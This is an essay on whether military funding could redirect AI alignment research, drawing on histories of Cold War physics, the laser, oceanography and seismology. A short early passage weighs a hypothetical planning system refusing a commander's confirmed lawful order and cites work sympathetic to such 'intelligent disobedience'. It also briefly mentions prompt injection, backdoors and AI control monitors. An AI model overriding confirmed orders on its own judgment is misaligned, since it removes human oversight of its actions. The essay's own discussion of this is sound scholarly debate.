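# How Defense Patronage Could Redirect the Agenda of Alignment Research

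## Defense patronage and the directions of alignment research

Alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what people intend, and to find and limit the damage when they do something else. The field is young, and AI companies, philanthropists and civilian government institutes have paid for most of it. Armed forces have funded science for much longer. The US Department of Defense accounted for half of all federal research and development money in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). In *AI-Military Integration Under President Trump*, Chaudhry (2025) said the military receives 20 to 50 times as much government AI money as everyone else, a rough figure from a five-minute talk. Even a small fraction of the military's AI money would be a large sum for alignment research.

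Defense patronage is the funding of research by military or intelligence agencies, and the influence that comes with it. This influence can affect problem choice (which questions researchers work on), the methods they use, and how openly they publish. A redirection is a change in any of these that would not have happened without the patron, so growth alone does not count. Historians of American physics have long argued over a strong claim of this kind, the distortion thesis, which holds that military money turned the science away from the questions it would otherwise have pursued.

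### What alignment researchers work on

Researchers disagree about where alignment ends and the rest of AI safety begins. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, uses "alignment" for building or modifying AI to match intended behavior, goals and values, and "control" for monitoring and intervening once a system exists. Studying the effects of funding requires a broader sense of "alignment" that covers both.

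Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behavior, often by studying its internal workings. They might look for a pattern of internal activity that appears when a model gives a false answer despite having information that shows it is false, then suppress the pattern and see whether the answer changes. Such work can show where alignment training failed, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) also warns that the same tools could help someone remove a model's safety mechanisms.

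AI control limits the harm an AI system can do even if it is not aligned. A company might let a powerful model write software while a weaker, better-trusted model checks each change and passes suspicious ones to a person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) called this field "nascent" in February. (DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, uses "control" more broadly, for the reliable execution of human intent.)

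Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended under attack. The attack can be a few stickers that make a car's vision software misread a road sign, or an instruction on a web page that hijacks an AI assistant. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) groups several topics under robustness, including training on simulated attacks, the search for backdoors planted in a model, and behavior on data unlike the training data.

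Evaluation measures what a system can do and what it tends to do. A standard example is testing whether a model could give a malicious user substantial help with a cyberattack. Results can be fragile. *The Singapore Consensus* notes that simple changes in experimental design can lead to very different results in tests of a model's values.

Scalable oversight is the study of how to judge AI work that people cannot easily check. In one scheme, debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge who knows less than either. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reported no documented case, as of October 2026, of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

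Value learning aims to make a system learn and act on human values, even when those values conflict with an operator's orders. A system might infer what people care about from their choices, and keep asking them while it is unsure. People choose badly and disagree with one another, so the inference is hard even in principle.

Theoretical work on agents concerns what any goal-directed system would do, whatever its design. A typical problem is to find the conditions under which such a system would let people switch it off, even though it cannot reach its goal once it is off. The output is a definition or a theorem, and there may be nothing to demonstrate.

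### A lawful order that the system judges harmful

Intent alignment is easily confused with value learning. Paul Christiano, the researcher most associated with the term "intent alignment", described it on the podcast AXRP (2021) as the property that "your AI is trying to do what you want it to do". This defines alignment by motive, so a system that sincerely tries to follow an order but misreads it is still intent-aligned, even though it performs the task badly.

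Suppose a military planning system receives an order, cleared by the commander's lawyers, to cut a town's electricity for three days. The system estimates that several patients who depend on machines at home will die, and judges that the operation's benefits don't justify those deaths. An intent-aligned system would tell the commander about the patients, since the commander would presumably want to know, and might ask for confirmation. It would then cut the power if the commander confirmed. A system built to act on human values more widely might still refuse. The two systems behave identically until the commander confirms, so a test that ended at the warning could not distinguish them.

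It isn't obvious which design is better. Refusal protects people whose interests the operator has discounted, but it also puts a machine's moral judgment, which may be mistaken, above that of an officer who answers for the decision. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) is sympathetic to refusal and treats it, when well guided, as a form of cooperation over values. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) takes a military view and defines alignment as consistency with the goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement that human commanders set. This allows for ethics, including the avoidance of civilian harm. But because commanders set the constraints, a system that met the definition would probably have to cut the power once the commander had weighed the deaths and confirmed the order.

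### How US defense money reaches a researcher

The Pentagon sorts its research and development budget by type of work, using codes 6.1 to 6.8. It calls the first three codes "science and technology," and they cover most of the university research it funds. The definitions below condense the department's financial regulation, as reproduced in MITRE's *Budget Activity Codes*. The alignment examples are hypothetical.

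| Code | What it covers | Alignment work that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 Basic research | Fundamental knowledge with no specific application in mind, in fields related to long-term national security needs | A theory of when a goal-directed system accepts correction |
| 6.2 Applied research | Study of how to meet a recognized need, short of developing a particular system | A method for finding backdoors in the kinds of model the services plan to use |
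| 6.3 Advanced technology development | Components and prototypes for field experiments or simulated environments | A monitor for AI agents, on trial in a mock command post |

Together the three codes received $18.9 billion in fiscal 2025, or 13 percent of the Pentagon's research and development money, by the Congressional Research Service's count. Almost three times as much went to upgrading systems already in service or close to it. An earlier edition of the service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports that universities received $1.6 billion of the $2.8 billion spent on basic research in fiscal 2021. The Pentagon, according to the same edition, provided all federal funding for basic research in aerospace engineering at universities and 79 percent in metallurgy and materials.

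Congress appropriates the money, but at DARPA an individual program manager chooses much of what gets funded. To start a program, the manager must answer a fixed list of questions and then pitch the program to the agency's leaders. The questions, listed in the Computing Research Association's *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021), include what is new in the approach, who cares, what it will cost, and what the mid-term and final "exams" will be.

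The manager then drafts a solicitation, usually a "broad agency announcement". An announcement for a specific program sets out technical goals, metrics and thresholds. DARPA's guide to these announcements (2023) requires proposals to be judged on scientific and technical merit, contribution and relevance to the agency's mission, and realistic cost, and the manager may add other criteria. Government employees review whole proposals, and outside specialists may comment on the parts they know. The manager then recommends winners based on the reviews and independent judgment, and a senior official, generally the office director, checks that the choices fit the agency's needs.

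This is a lot of discretion for one person, but the guide forbids managers to replace a proposer's original ideas with their own. The agency therefore influences research mainly by choosing the question and how answers are tested, and researchers keep a good deal of freedom over the answer.

Winners receive a grant, a cooperative agreement, a procurement contract or an "other transaction", an agreement outside the ordinary procurement rules. In one recent announcement, DARPA asks bidders for a schedule of milestones and payments, and it may drop teams between phases of a program. Projects typically run four to six years, according to *The DARPA Model*. DARPA's *Program Managers* says that managers typically serve less than five years, and its *Commitment to Small Businesses* adds that a program typically ends when its manager leaves. Research that needs fifteen years of theory would have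 to keep its funding under several managers or move to another office.

The research offices of the Army, Navy and Air Force have relied more on unsolicited proposals from scientists. In *Department of Defense R & D in the University*, Glantz and Albers (1974) examined how this worked at Stanford, where faculty held 111 defense contracts on one day in February 1971. Both were critics of the arrangement, but they found no coercion. Outside referees judged a proposal's scientific merit, scientists in a military laboratory judged whether it would help their own work, and both had to approve it. The agencies received four to ten proposals for each one they could fund, so they could choose those that suited them.

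### Four effects of a patron's money

Researchers who need money have options besides changing their questions. *Researchers' responses to their funding situation* (Laudel, 2023) distinguishes trying to change the funding environment, finding new ways to acquire money, finding new ways to use it, and adapting the research itself. Only the last changes which problems researchers choose. From outside, though, all of them can look like a field shifting toward its funder's interests, so it helps to distinguish four effects.

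A patron can add researchers. Physics Today's *Cold War science* relays the historian Benjamin Wilson's argument that the field of nonlinear optics grew out of the hope, in the early 1960s, of shooting down missiles with lasers. If defense money doubled the number of people working on adversarial robustness and everyone else carried on as before, value learning would make up a smaller share of alignment research without losing any researchers. This growth would become redirection if students and jobs that would have gone to value learning went to adversarial robustness instead.

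A patron can also move researchers from other topics, but this seems to be expensive. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used data from the US National Institutes of Health to estimate how scientists respond to targeted grants, and found that it takes a substantial amount of money to shift a scientist's work even slightly. Established biomedical scientists may be harder to move than people in a field as young as alignment, so the result applies only loosely. Serrano Velarde (2018), in *The Way We Ask for Money*, cites evidence that where competition for grants is strong, researchers tend to fit their agendas to the available programs and avoid risky projects.

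Sometimes defense funding changes only how research is described. One of the Stanford contracts paid for a study of disordered semiconductors. The Army's file connected the work to night-viewing devices, but the physicist in charge objected that "absolutely no connection can be made" between the two. The Army's monitor for the contract defended the file, saying that pressure from Congress had led the Army to write such statements but that they recorded why it had been funding the work all along. The Army office's chief scientist thought that whether research counted as basic depended on who was looking at it. Because such relabeling need not change the research itself, keyword counts are hard to trust. Around 2020, CSET, a Georgetown University research center, reviewed the Pentagon's research budget and found the word "trust" in only 11 of 287 components related to AI. A later rise in that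 number could reflect new research or just a change in wording.

A patron changes methods most directly by changing the standard of success, and this effect is the hardest to see because the topic keeps its name and its people. Suppose the final test of an interpretability program is whether soldiers make better decisions with the tool than without it. A simplified story about a model's internal workings would pass if it improved decisions, while a correct account that no soldier could use would fail. After a few years of such tests, researchers who had joined to find out what models are really computing would be doing something else.

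Military funding can redirect research without making it secret. DARPA's guide tells managers to consider, while drafting the solicitation, whether the work will count as fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish, and whether it will need publication restrictions. After the Second World War, the Pentagon funded basic research on campus generously while practically all universities banned secret work there, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982).

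### What could count as evidence of redirection

Any claim of redirection rests on a comparison with a version of the field that never existed. Three defense research officials told the Stanford investigators that laser physics would not have had the same support there without the Pentagon, that another agency would probably have funded different kinds of projects, and that theoretical statistics could not have developed in the same areas. This testimony is useful, but officials who have to justify a budget have a reason to overstate their influence, and professors have a reason to understate it. Professors may also honestly fail to notice it. If an agency funds one proposal in ten, it shapes the field through its choices, even though every winner may be doing exactly the work he or she wanted to do.

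Comparing similar groups provides better evidence. *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain* compared biomedical researchers in privately funded centers with colleagues in an ordinary department of the same Danish public university, and found that scientists felt considerable pressure to adapt their research. But the study relies on their perceptions, and a rich center may simply hire people who already share its funder's interests.

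Sudden changes in funding rules also help show how military patronage affects research. The Mansfield Amendment, in the defense authorization for fiscal 1970, barred the Pentagon from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Glantz and Albers found that it made little difference to the work at Stanford because most of the contracts already met the test. They took this as a sign that military need had guided the selection all along. But the work could also have continued unchanged if the paperwork had been rewritten to satisfy the law, and the Pentagon conceded some truth in the charge that the amendment had caused its descriptions of the research to differ from the professors'. Rejected proposals would help settle such disputes because they show what researchers wanted to do and could not, but agencies seldom publish them.

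A military reason for a grant is not enough to show that the grant redirected research. The Navy paid for Stanford's superconducting accelerator because it was interested in the refrigeration, which promised more compact and reliable electronics on ships. Most of the physics done with the accelerator had no apparent military use. To show redirection, one would need evidence that the research questions changed at about the time the funding began or ended, while comparable researchers without the funding carried on as before.

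## American physics under military funding, 1945–1960

The best-known statement of the distortion thesis is the historian Paul Forman's 1987 article "Behind Quantum Electronics", which argues that military money changed the character of American physics as well as its size. Forman's evidence is strongest on the funding itself, thinner on how it changed the content of research, and thinnest on how that changed what physicists believed about their own work.

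### Forman's argument

US funding for basic research in physics grew 25-fold in the fifteen years that began just before the war, according to a lecture on Forman's article by Kaiser (2020), a historian of physics at MIT. Forman also examined where the money came from. Defense-related agencies supplied 96 percent of the funds for basic physics research at universities in 1949 and 98 percent by 1954, even though the country had set up a civilian alternative, the National Science Foundation, in 1950.

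These percentages include the Atomic Energy Commission, a formally civilian agency that ran the nuclear weapons complex. Kaiser's lecture slides, *Cold War Classroom* (2020), label the whole sum "from military", which is less precise than what he said in the lecture. The distinction matters because the Commission also paid for most of the big particle accelerators, which physicists used to search for new particles. The percentages are also a poor guide to how physicists divided their time, because they measure dollars, and theoretical work cost much less than accelerators.

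American physics depended on military funding. When President Eisenhower cut military research spending in 1953, universities scaled down their programs and Boston University closed its optics laboratory, according to a history from Optica, the optics society. But the field's dependence on this funding for its size doesn't show that the military also chose its research questions.

Forman's claim about content concerns fields such as solid-state physics and quantum electronics, which uses the quantum behavior of atoms and molecules to generate and amplify radiation. *Properties and Phenomena* (Weisel, 2008) summarizes his argument that military funding and secrecy profoundly affected many specialties in these fields. Basic research depended on what the physicist Lee DuBridge called "the crumbs that fall from the table of a weapon development program". The historian Stuart Leslie, who studied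 MIT and Stanford, went further, concluding that military interests steered academic scientists away from research that might have been more fruitful.

Finally, Forman argued that physicists mistakenly believed they were doing pure science, while their patrons valued the work only as a means to military ends. He wrote that the physicists "pretended a fundamental character to their work that it scarcely had".

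Physicists knew the general situation. In *Physics, physicists, and security*, Phelps and Pollard (1956) told readers of Physics Today that a high proportion of American physicists' working hours had been related to national security, "in one way or another", for fifteen years. A physicist could accept this about the profession and still be wrong about his or her own project, which is the mistake Forman had in mind. The Stanford physicist who saw no connection between disordered semiconductors and night-viewing devices may have made this mistake.

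There is also evidence that much of the independence was real. Kaiser says an internal Pentagon audit concluded in 1969 that paying for physics doctorates unrelated to defense had been a terrible investment. If the auditors were right, a good deal of military-funded physics had not served the military. A 2022 essay in The Point similarly rejects the idea of a Faustian bargain, arguing that most scientists who took the money had their own projects with no obvious military use, which the Pentagon funded just in case.

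### From radar to the laser

Quantum electronics is the field in Forman's title, and its best-documented episode is the invention of the laser. Invention & Technology's *Amazing Light* traces the physics to Albert Einstein's 1917 work on light. An atom or molecule with extra energy can release it spontaneously, but a passing wave of the right frequency can also trigger the release, and the new radiation then strengthens the wave. A device that keeps enough atoms or molecules in the high-energy state can therefore amplify radiation. It is called a maser if it amplifies microwaves and a laser if it amplifies visible or infrared light.

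The armed services were interested in shorter wavelengths for radar because they promised smaller equipment and sharper images, but ordinary electronic tubes were hard to build for them. Charles Townes and two colleagues got the first maser oscillator working in 1954 at Columbia University, where the services jointly funded the Columbia Radiation Laboratory. According to Bromberg's *The Birth of the Laser* (1988), a staff member of the Air Force's basic research office suggested to Townes and other senior physicists at the laboratory early in 1957 that they try for much shorter wavelengths.

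Most physicists expected this to get harder at shorter wavelengths. Townes worked through the equations that September and found that visible light would probably be easier than infrared. He and Arthur Schawlow of Bell Telephone Laboratories wrote up the theory, waited for AT&T to file a patent application, and sent the paper to the *Physical Review*, which published it in December 1958, less than two years after the Air Force had suggested the idea. Meanwhile, Townes had asked the Air Force to fund a laser, citing its value for spectroscopy and for measuring lengths, and the money came quickly.

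Gordon Gould, who had left Columbia without finishing a doctorate, took similar ideas to TRG, a small company that lived mainly on military contracts. TRG asked ARPA, as DARPA was then called, for $300,000. ARPA was looking for ways to shoot down missiles and had more money than it could easily spend, so it awarded TRG $999,000 for a secret program. Gould still presented some unclassified calculations from the program at a conference in June 1959.

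Neither route produced the first laser, which Theodore Maiman built in 1960 at Hughes Research Laboratories, with company funds and despite his immediate supervisor's doubts. By the end of that year American teams had five kinds of laser working, including two from IBM and one from Bell. It is therefore hard to argue that the laser needed ARPA's contract, but less clear that it would have come in 1960 without the military. Maiman had just designed a maser for the Army's Signal Corps, the first signs of laser action came from a ruby left over from maser experiments, and Hughes was a defense contractor. Ali Javan, who led Bell's work on a gas laser, had been a postdoctoral researcher in Townes's group for four years.

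The clearest case of any of these people changing their questions because of the patron is at IBM. The Office of Naval Research had asked Townes to organize a conference on quantum electronics, which took place in September 1959. Peter Sorokin of IBM later recalled that he and Mirek Stevenson came back from it and decided "to drop what we were doing" and concentrate on the new field. The Navy had helped prompt this change at very little cost, but the two had already picked out promising materials before the conference, and their group leader had begun moving toward lasers after reading the paper by Schawlow and Townes.

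Bromberg explains the rush to build a laser mostly by overlapping interests. Spectroscopists wanted a better instrument, telephone companies wanted to send more messages, and ARPA wanted a weapon. Building a laser also posed real problems in atomic physics. The military's research officers also had loyalties to their own disciplines and did not simply pass on orders.

Military influence is easier to see after 1960. In a 1962 letter, an Army general wrote that the laser might be "the biggest breakthrough in the weapons area since the atomic bomb". The Army's ordnance research office gave 23 universities a total of $2.7 million for optical facilities, with the stated aim of stimulating "defense oriented research in modern optics". Seidel's *How the Military Responded to the Laser* (1988) argues that plentiful cash and rivalry between the services led to a premature shift from exploring lasers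 to scaling them up. His complaint that the military damaged its own program is narrower than Forman's.

### Flourishing and distortion

Daniel Kevles answered Forman in 1990 with *Cold war and hot physics*, which argues that physics "flourished" broadly under defense patronage. High-energy particle physics grew along with the branches that had direct military uses, quantum electronics and microelectronics. If military funding had simply pulled physicists toward devices, particle physics should have suffered.

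The Atomic Energy Commission had odd reasons for funding particle accelerators. In 1948 its scientific advisers said that one accelerator of a new high-energy class was enough for scientific purposes, but the Commission built two to avoid hurting physicists' morale. A 1951 memo, which Kaiser reproduces in the slides, based the number of accelerators on the number of nuclear physicists available, at five per machine, and tied the building program to the state of international affairs. In 1950 the physicist Henry Smyth called scientific manpower a "war commodity" to be "stockpiled". In 1953, three-quarters of the physicists who completed doctorates with the Commission's support went to work for it.

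So the Commission was partly paying for a reserve of trained people, and it could let them study what they liked in the meantime. This supports both Kevles's view of problem choice and Forman's remark that the patrons' interest was merely instrumental, which is compatible with a great deal of freedom.

Total funding, papers and members can't show whether physics shifted toward devices, because every specialty can grow while some grow faster than others. A better test would track the share of physicists in each specialty over time and compare it with the same figures for a country with a smaller military research budget. The best scientists were also scarce. Physics Today's *Research and national security* (1950) noted that those most in demand for applied projects were often those best prepared for basic research. A larger budget could not immediately produce more of them.

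There is a more philosophical objection to the word "distortion", which is that it implies a true course from which physics departed. Physics has never had one. Before the war, philanthropists paid for the great telescopes, and they had their own tastes. I find this convincing against any claim that military money corrupted an otherwise pure science. It has less force against a claim of redirection, because physics without the military's money need not have been pure either. (Naomi Oreskes has since answered the same objection with evidence from oceanography.)

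It is hard to say what physicists would have done without military money, partly because they had started to change course before the peacetime contracts arrived. Galison (1988), in *Physics Between War and Peace*, found that Harvard's physicists were already planning their expansion in 1944. Edwin Kemble told the university that spectroscopy, long a Harvard specialty, now faced diminishing returns and that the promising problems lay in nuclear and solid-state physics. These were ordinary scientific reasons for changing fields, but Kemble also appealed to national safety, and the war had just shown everyone what nuclear physics could do. Crediting military grants with the whole difference between Harvard physics in 1938 and in 1955 would overstate their effect.

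According to Weisel's summary, the historian Roger Geiger thinks Forman and Leslie exaggerated the harm because, at least in the early years, "the interests of patrons and those of scientists largely coincided". That seems broadly right about the people who got contracts, but it is less informative about those who did not apply or whose proposals failed.

Weisel's own subject, plasma physics, allows a better test because the pressure on it rose and fell. Plasmas are ionized gases, which physicists study in stars, space, industry and attempts to generate power by nuclear fusion. American fusion research was secret from 1951 to 1958, partly because a working reactor could have made material for bombs. Fundamental work went on inside the secret program, though secrecy delayed the publication of one basic result. In 1955 a Princeton group presented a general method for deciding whether a plasma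 is stable, but only at closed meetings, and the method reached the open literature three years later.

Fusion research was then poorly funded in the 1960s and well funded in the 1970s. Weisel compares the two decades and concludes that the well-funded fusion effort narrowed plasma physicists' idea of what counted as basic research and tended to weaken other work on plasmas. One would expect this pattern from redirection, and it appears as a change over time within one field. However, the goal in those years was electric power, so the case shows what a dominant applied patron can do and isn't specific to military funding.

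### The same physicists, both kinds of work

Bromberg returned to the dispute in *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006), which examines quantum electronics and the neighboring field of quantum optics. Forman and others who held the distortion thesis had used these fields as their standard examples. Bromberg read physicists' papers in both fields and found that the scientists who worked on military devices were pursuing fundamental and foundational topics at the same time. The main example is Marlan Scully, whose applied and basic research each contributed to the other.

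This is strong evidence against one version of the thesis, in which device work keeps a physicist from thinking about deeper questions, because Scully's case is where that effect should have been most likely to appear. One productive career is much weaker evidence against a claim about the whole field. Scully could do both kinds of work, but perhaps many others had time only for the kind that paid. Scully also earned a doctorate in the mid-1960s, after the period Forman's article covers, 1940 to 1960. A fuller test would compare how much foundational work physicists did with and without military contracts.

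By 2010 historians had mostly stopped looking for a single verdict on military patronage. Heyck and Kaiser's *Introduction* (2010) surveys newer work and concludes that military patronage made all kinds of research possible without determining the results. One of its examples is a study of Soviet refugees. The military funded this line of inquiry, but the study found the Soviet system more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe.

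### Crowded classrooms

Kaiser criticizes Forman's analysis as "dollar determinism", saying that it claims money changes ideas without explaining how. His own research traces in detail one way that money influenced ideas, through the teaching of quantum mechanics.

In the 1930s, American physics courses included a good deal of philosophy. Besides calculating, students had to discuss what the uncertainty principle implies about physical explanation, or what role an observer plays in a measurement. From 1929 to 1969, doctoral students at Caltech recorded the questions from their oral exams in a shared set of notebooks. The tone of the entries changed in the early 1950s. One student, who had prepared from the older entries, complained that the effort spent on paradoxes "was of no use in the exam". Another advised memorizing the stock problems. Reviewers began to praise textbooks for leaving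 philosophy out.

Physicists still have not solved the puzzles. Other historians have suggested that urgent war work turned physicists into pragmatists, and Kaiser accepts that this happened to some. But several veterans of the wartime laboratories later taught quantum mechanics in the old philosophical way. The job market doesn't explain the change either, since the style of a department's course did not correlate with where its students found jobs.

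Class size fits better. Kaiser collected lecture notes from graduate courses of the 1950s and looked up how many students had enrolled.

| Type of course | Average enrollment | Share of notes on interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Philosophical" | 12.7 | 12.8% |
| "Pragmatic" | 39.3 | 2.6% |

A professor can discuss the meaning of a measurement with a dozen students and read their essays, but with forty it is far easier to set calculations and check the answers. Kaiser warns against taking the numbers too precisely, and he sorted the courses by style, which partly accounts for the gap in the last column. The difference in enrollment is more informative, though large departments may have differed from small ones in other ways too.

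The change over time supports the same conclusion. Kaiser and several assistants examined 6,261 problems in 33 graduate textbooks that American physicists published between 1949 and 1978. While enrollments were growing, about a tenth of the problems required an answer in words. After enrollments collapsed around 1970, the share rose to almost half. Stanford's physics department, overwhelmed by the number of students, had used a true-false general exam for nearly twenty years. After that number fell by more than half, the department revised the exam, and essay questions made up 40 percent of the new version.

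The crowding cannot be blamed on defense patronage alone. Some of it came from the GI Bill, which helped veterans go to college, and from jobs at growing industrial laboratories. Research money from defense agencies also supported graduate students. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which put a billion dollars into "defense" fields including physics. That money was for national security but did not come from a military agency, and it arrived years after the Caltech exams had changed. Physicists also pushed for growth. Isidor Rabi, who chaired the president's science advisers, urged Eisenhower to use Sputnik as a pretext for training more scientists.

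Comparisons with other countries help separate the effects of crowding from those of Pentagon funding. In Western Europe, where enrollments put little pressure on departments, textbooks kept their long philosophical sections, which some American reviewers found "excessive". In Canada and Britain, both enrollments and textbooks followed a pattern like the American one. This strengthens the case that crowding changed the teaching. Unless Canadian and British authors were mainly copying American books, it also weakens the case that American military money was essential. I think defense patronage was one large cause of the crowding in the United States, but an equally rapid expansion under a civilian patron would probably have had much the same effect on the classroom.

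The effect also reached research, through hiring and promotion. In the mid-1950s Berkeley denied tenure to Roland Good, a young theorist who worked on the foundations of quantum field theory. The department's reports described him as a productive researcher and an effective teacher. But the department had very many graduate students who needed thesis topics, and Good's research was "not the sort of work that can readily be used for Ph.D. theses".

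## Oceanography and seismology: what the Navy and ARPA paid to know

One patron could change oceanography or seismology much more easily than physics, which was already a large, established science when military money arrived. American oceanography was small and poor before the Second World War, and Norwegian, British and German researchers led the field, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage*. Seismology was also a small discipline when the Pentagon took an interest in 1959.

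Oceanographers and seismologists both supplied evidence for plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of slowly moving plates. The military kept some of the oceanographers' evidence secret, but it paid for seismologists to collect and share theirs.

### Sound, submarines and the deep sea

The fullest study of Navy patronage is *Science on a Mission* (2021) by Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard who trained as a geologist. She follows the three main American centers of ocean research: the Scripps Institution in San Diego, Woods Hole in Massachusetts, and the Lamont Geological Observatory at Columbia University. Forman and Kevles had disagreed over whether physicists kept control of their agenda. Oreskes instead asks how and why ocean science changed, and what oceanographers failed to learn as a result.

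The Navy wanted to find enemy submarines and hide its own. Submarine warfare depends on sound, which bends as it passes through water of different temperature, salinity and pressure. It bends sharply at the thermocline, a layer where the temperature drops quickly with depth, so a submarine below that layer can be hard to hear from above. Jouvenet (2022), in *L'océan sous surveillance*, explains that these conditions shift with the time of day and the season. One survey was not enough, so the Navy paid for expeditions to keep measuring. According to *Issues in Science and Technology*, the Navy's research office was the only patron of American oceanography for several decades. This is probably a slight exaggeration, because the National Science Foundation gradually took on part of that role.

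This money paid for a good deal of basic science. In a review also called *Science on a Mission*, Watkins and Ohnesorge describe how the Navy's trouble with the thermocline led to the Stommel–Arons model, an influential account of how water circulates in the deep ocean. Oreskes thinks the Navy drew researchers' attention to something almost everyone else had ignored. If so, the Navy redirected research in a way that benefited science.

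The Navy also paid for Alvin, a small crewed submersible meant for deep-water rescue and salvage. One early mission was the search for a hydrogen bomb that fell into the Mediterranean in January 1966 after a bomber's midair collision. The Navy recovered the bomb 80 days later from a depth of 870 meters. Scientists could not use Alvin for fundamental research during its first three years, and Oreskes found that they had shown little interest in doing so. In the 1970s a French-American expedition took Alvin to a mid-ocean ridge west of the Azores and found rugged volcanic terrain where people had imagined a calm and sterile seafloor. Researchers also used Alvin to study hydrothermal vents, hot springs surrounded by animals that live on chemical energy instead of sunlight.

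Popular histories of Alvin usually begin with the scientists' curiosity and leave out the Navy. Oceanographers used to joke that they painted their projects blue, inventing a naval use to get the money. Oreskes argues that they more often painted them white afterwards, describing work that the Navy wanted as pure science. This habit resembles the self-deception that Forman attributed to physicists. Watkins and Ohnesorge take it as a reason not to rely on what scientists say about a patron's influence on them.

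### The questions they left alone

Oreskes concludes from the archives that oceanographers could have made climate change a central topic at any time from the 1950s through the 1970s. Some wanted to, but military priorities left little room for it. Oceanographers also neglected marine life, and Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography* gives an example. In 1965 an American scientist proposed using the submersible Alvin to look for a giant squid in its natural surroundings, and the Navy refused. A Japanese team took the first underwater pictures of a live one in 2004.

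The squid proposal is a rare surviving example of a rejected project, but a civilian agency might have rejected it too, since no agency can fund everything. The claim about climate matters more and is harder to test. Without the Navy there would have been fewer oceanographers and ships, and perhaps no more climate research than there was. Oreskes's evidence that the Navy's priorities set the balance between topics is much stronger than any estimate of how much climate science the world lost.

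Some oceanographers objected at the time. In the Woods Hole Palace Revolt, staff members complained that the Navy had too much influence and that the institution was drifting away from basic science. They also disliked that researchers were told only what they needed for their own task, which they thought made unexpected discoveries less likely. Oreskes largely sides with them. She found that projects ended when they stopped looking useful to the Navy, even if scientists insisted on their intellectual value.

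### Maps that geologists could not see

In the 1950s and 1960s, oceanographers measured the shape of the seafloor in detail with the Navy's help, and the Navy classified the data. Only US citizens could get clearance to see it. Geologists were better placed than oceanographers to interpret the data, but most geologists had no access to it. Oreskes argues that this delayed the theory of plate tectonics, because observations could not become accepted facts until enough people had argued about them.

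The length of the delay is uncertain. Jouvenet's summary describes a delay of several decades, which seems too long for data gathered in the 1950s and 1960s, since most earth scientists had accepted the theory by about 1970. A delay of some years seems more plausible.

Oceanographers found ways around the rules. They published coarser maps, which showed the overall shape of the seafloor but concealed the underlying measurements. They also proposed schemes for weighing the scientific value of releasing data against the military value of keeping it secret. The coarser maps were better than nothing, but Oreskes notes that when few people know the data, important questions may never come up.

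### From submarines to climate

The Navy changed its funding policy in the 1970s, and its support fell steeply after the Cold War. Oceanographers had to find new uses for what they knew. A senior administrator at Woods Hole campaigned for burying nuclear waste under the seabed, and disputed or disregarded evidence that movements of the seafloor might make this unsafe.

A better-known attempt, Acoustic Thermometry of Ocean Climate, was a clever civilian use of naval acoustics. Sound travels faster in warmer water, so researchers could send loud pulses across an ocean, time their arrival, and work out the average temperature along the way. But marine biologists and environmental groups feared that the noise would harm whales and other animals, and some climate experts considered the project unnecessary because the evidence of warming was already overwhelming. The oceanographers treated much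 of the opposition as emotional and scientifically ignorant, even when it came from biologists, and were stunned when a California court ruled against them.

They were badly prepared for the dispute because hardly anyone had studied how underwater sound affects marine life. The Navy didn't need that research, and the results might have been inconvenient, since its own equipment was very noisy. This is the book's best example of a patron's priorities leaving a gap that later did harm, because the missing knowledge concerned the side effects of technology the patron had funded.

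Jouvenet finds Oreskes's argument persuasive but notes that three research centers are a small base for broad conclusions, and that comparative studies of other countries are still needed. A reviewer in Issues in Science and Technology wanted to hear the Navy's side, and doubts that anyone can separate disinterested from biased advice as precisely as Oreskes wants to. Prescod-Weinstein (2022), in *Even underwater, money talks*, reads the book as a study of power as well as money, since scientists with strong personalities and good connections could affect what the Navy's funding produced.

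### A bomb or an earthquake

Seismologists gained their patron because of a treaty to ban nuclear tests. In the 1950s, radioactive fallout created public pressure for a ban, and the United States insisted on being able to detect violations. Tests in the atmosphere were fairly easy to detect, but in September 1957 the United States exploded a bomb called Rainier deep enough underground to contain all its radioactive debris. From a distance, only seismic waves could reveal such a test, and about ten earthquakes a day produce waves of similar size, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996).

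Experts from both blocs met in Geneva in 1958 with data from this one underground test. Their main idea was to tell explosions from earthquakes by the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, so the ground should first move up at some stations and down at others. On real recordings, background noise often hides the first movement, but the experts still agreed on a plan for about 170 monitoring posts.

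That October, new American tests suggested detection would be harder than the experts had thought, and the two sides met again in late 1959. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* reconstructs the meetings from the verbatim records. The Soviet scientists left out stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometers away, where the Earth's structure weakens the signals, while the Americans insisted on using all the data. From largely the same data, the two sides derived different relations between seismic magnitude, M, and explosive yield, Y, in kilotons.

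| | American scientists | Soviet scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | M = 3.65 + log Y | M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y |
| Magnitude of a one-kiloton test | 3.65 | 4.2 |
| Earthquakes a year above that size | 25,000 | 3,000 |

A difference of about half a unit in magnitude thus made the problem look eight times larger to the Americans. Every scientist's position matched his nationality, but that doesn't mean they were simply following orders. Hans Bethe, a physicist who wanted a test ban, joined an opponent of the ban in presenting a theory that a bomb exploded in a huge cavity would produce a signal up to 300 times weaker. Barth also found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments.

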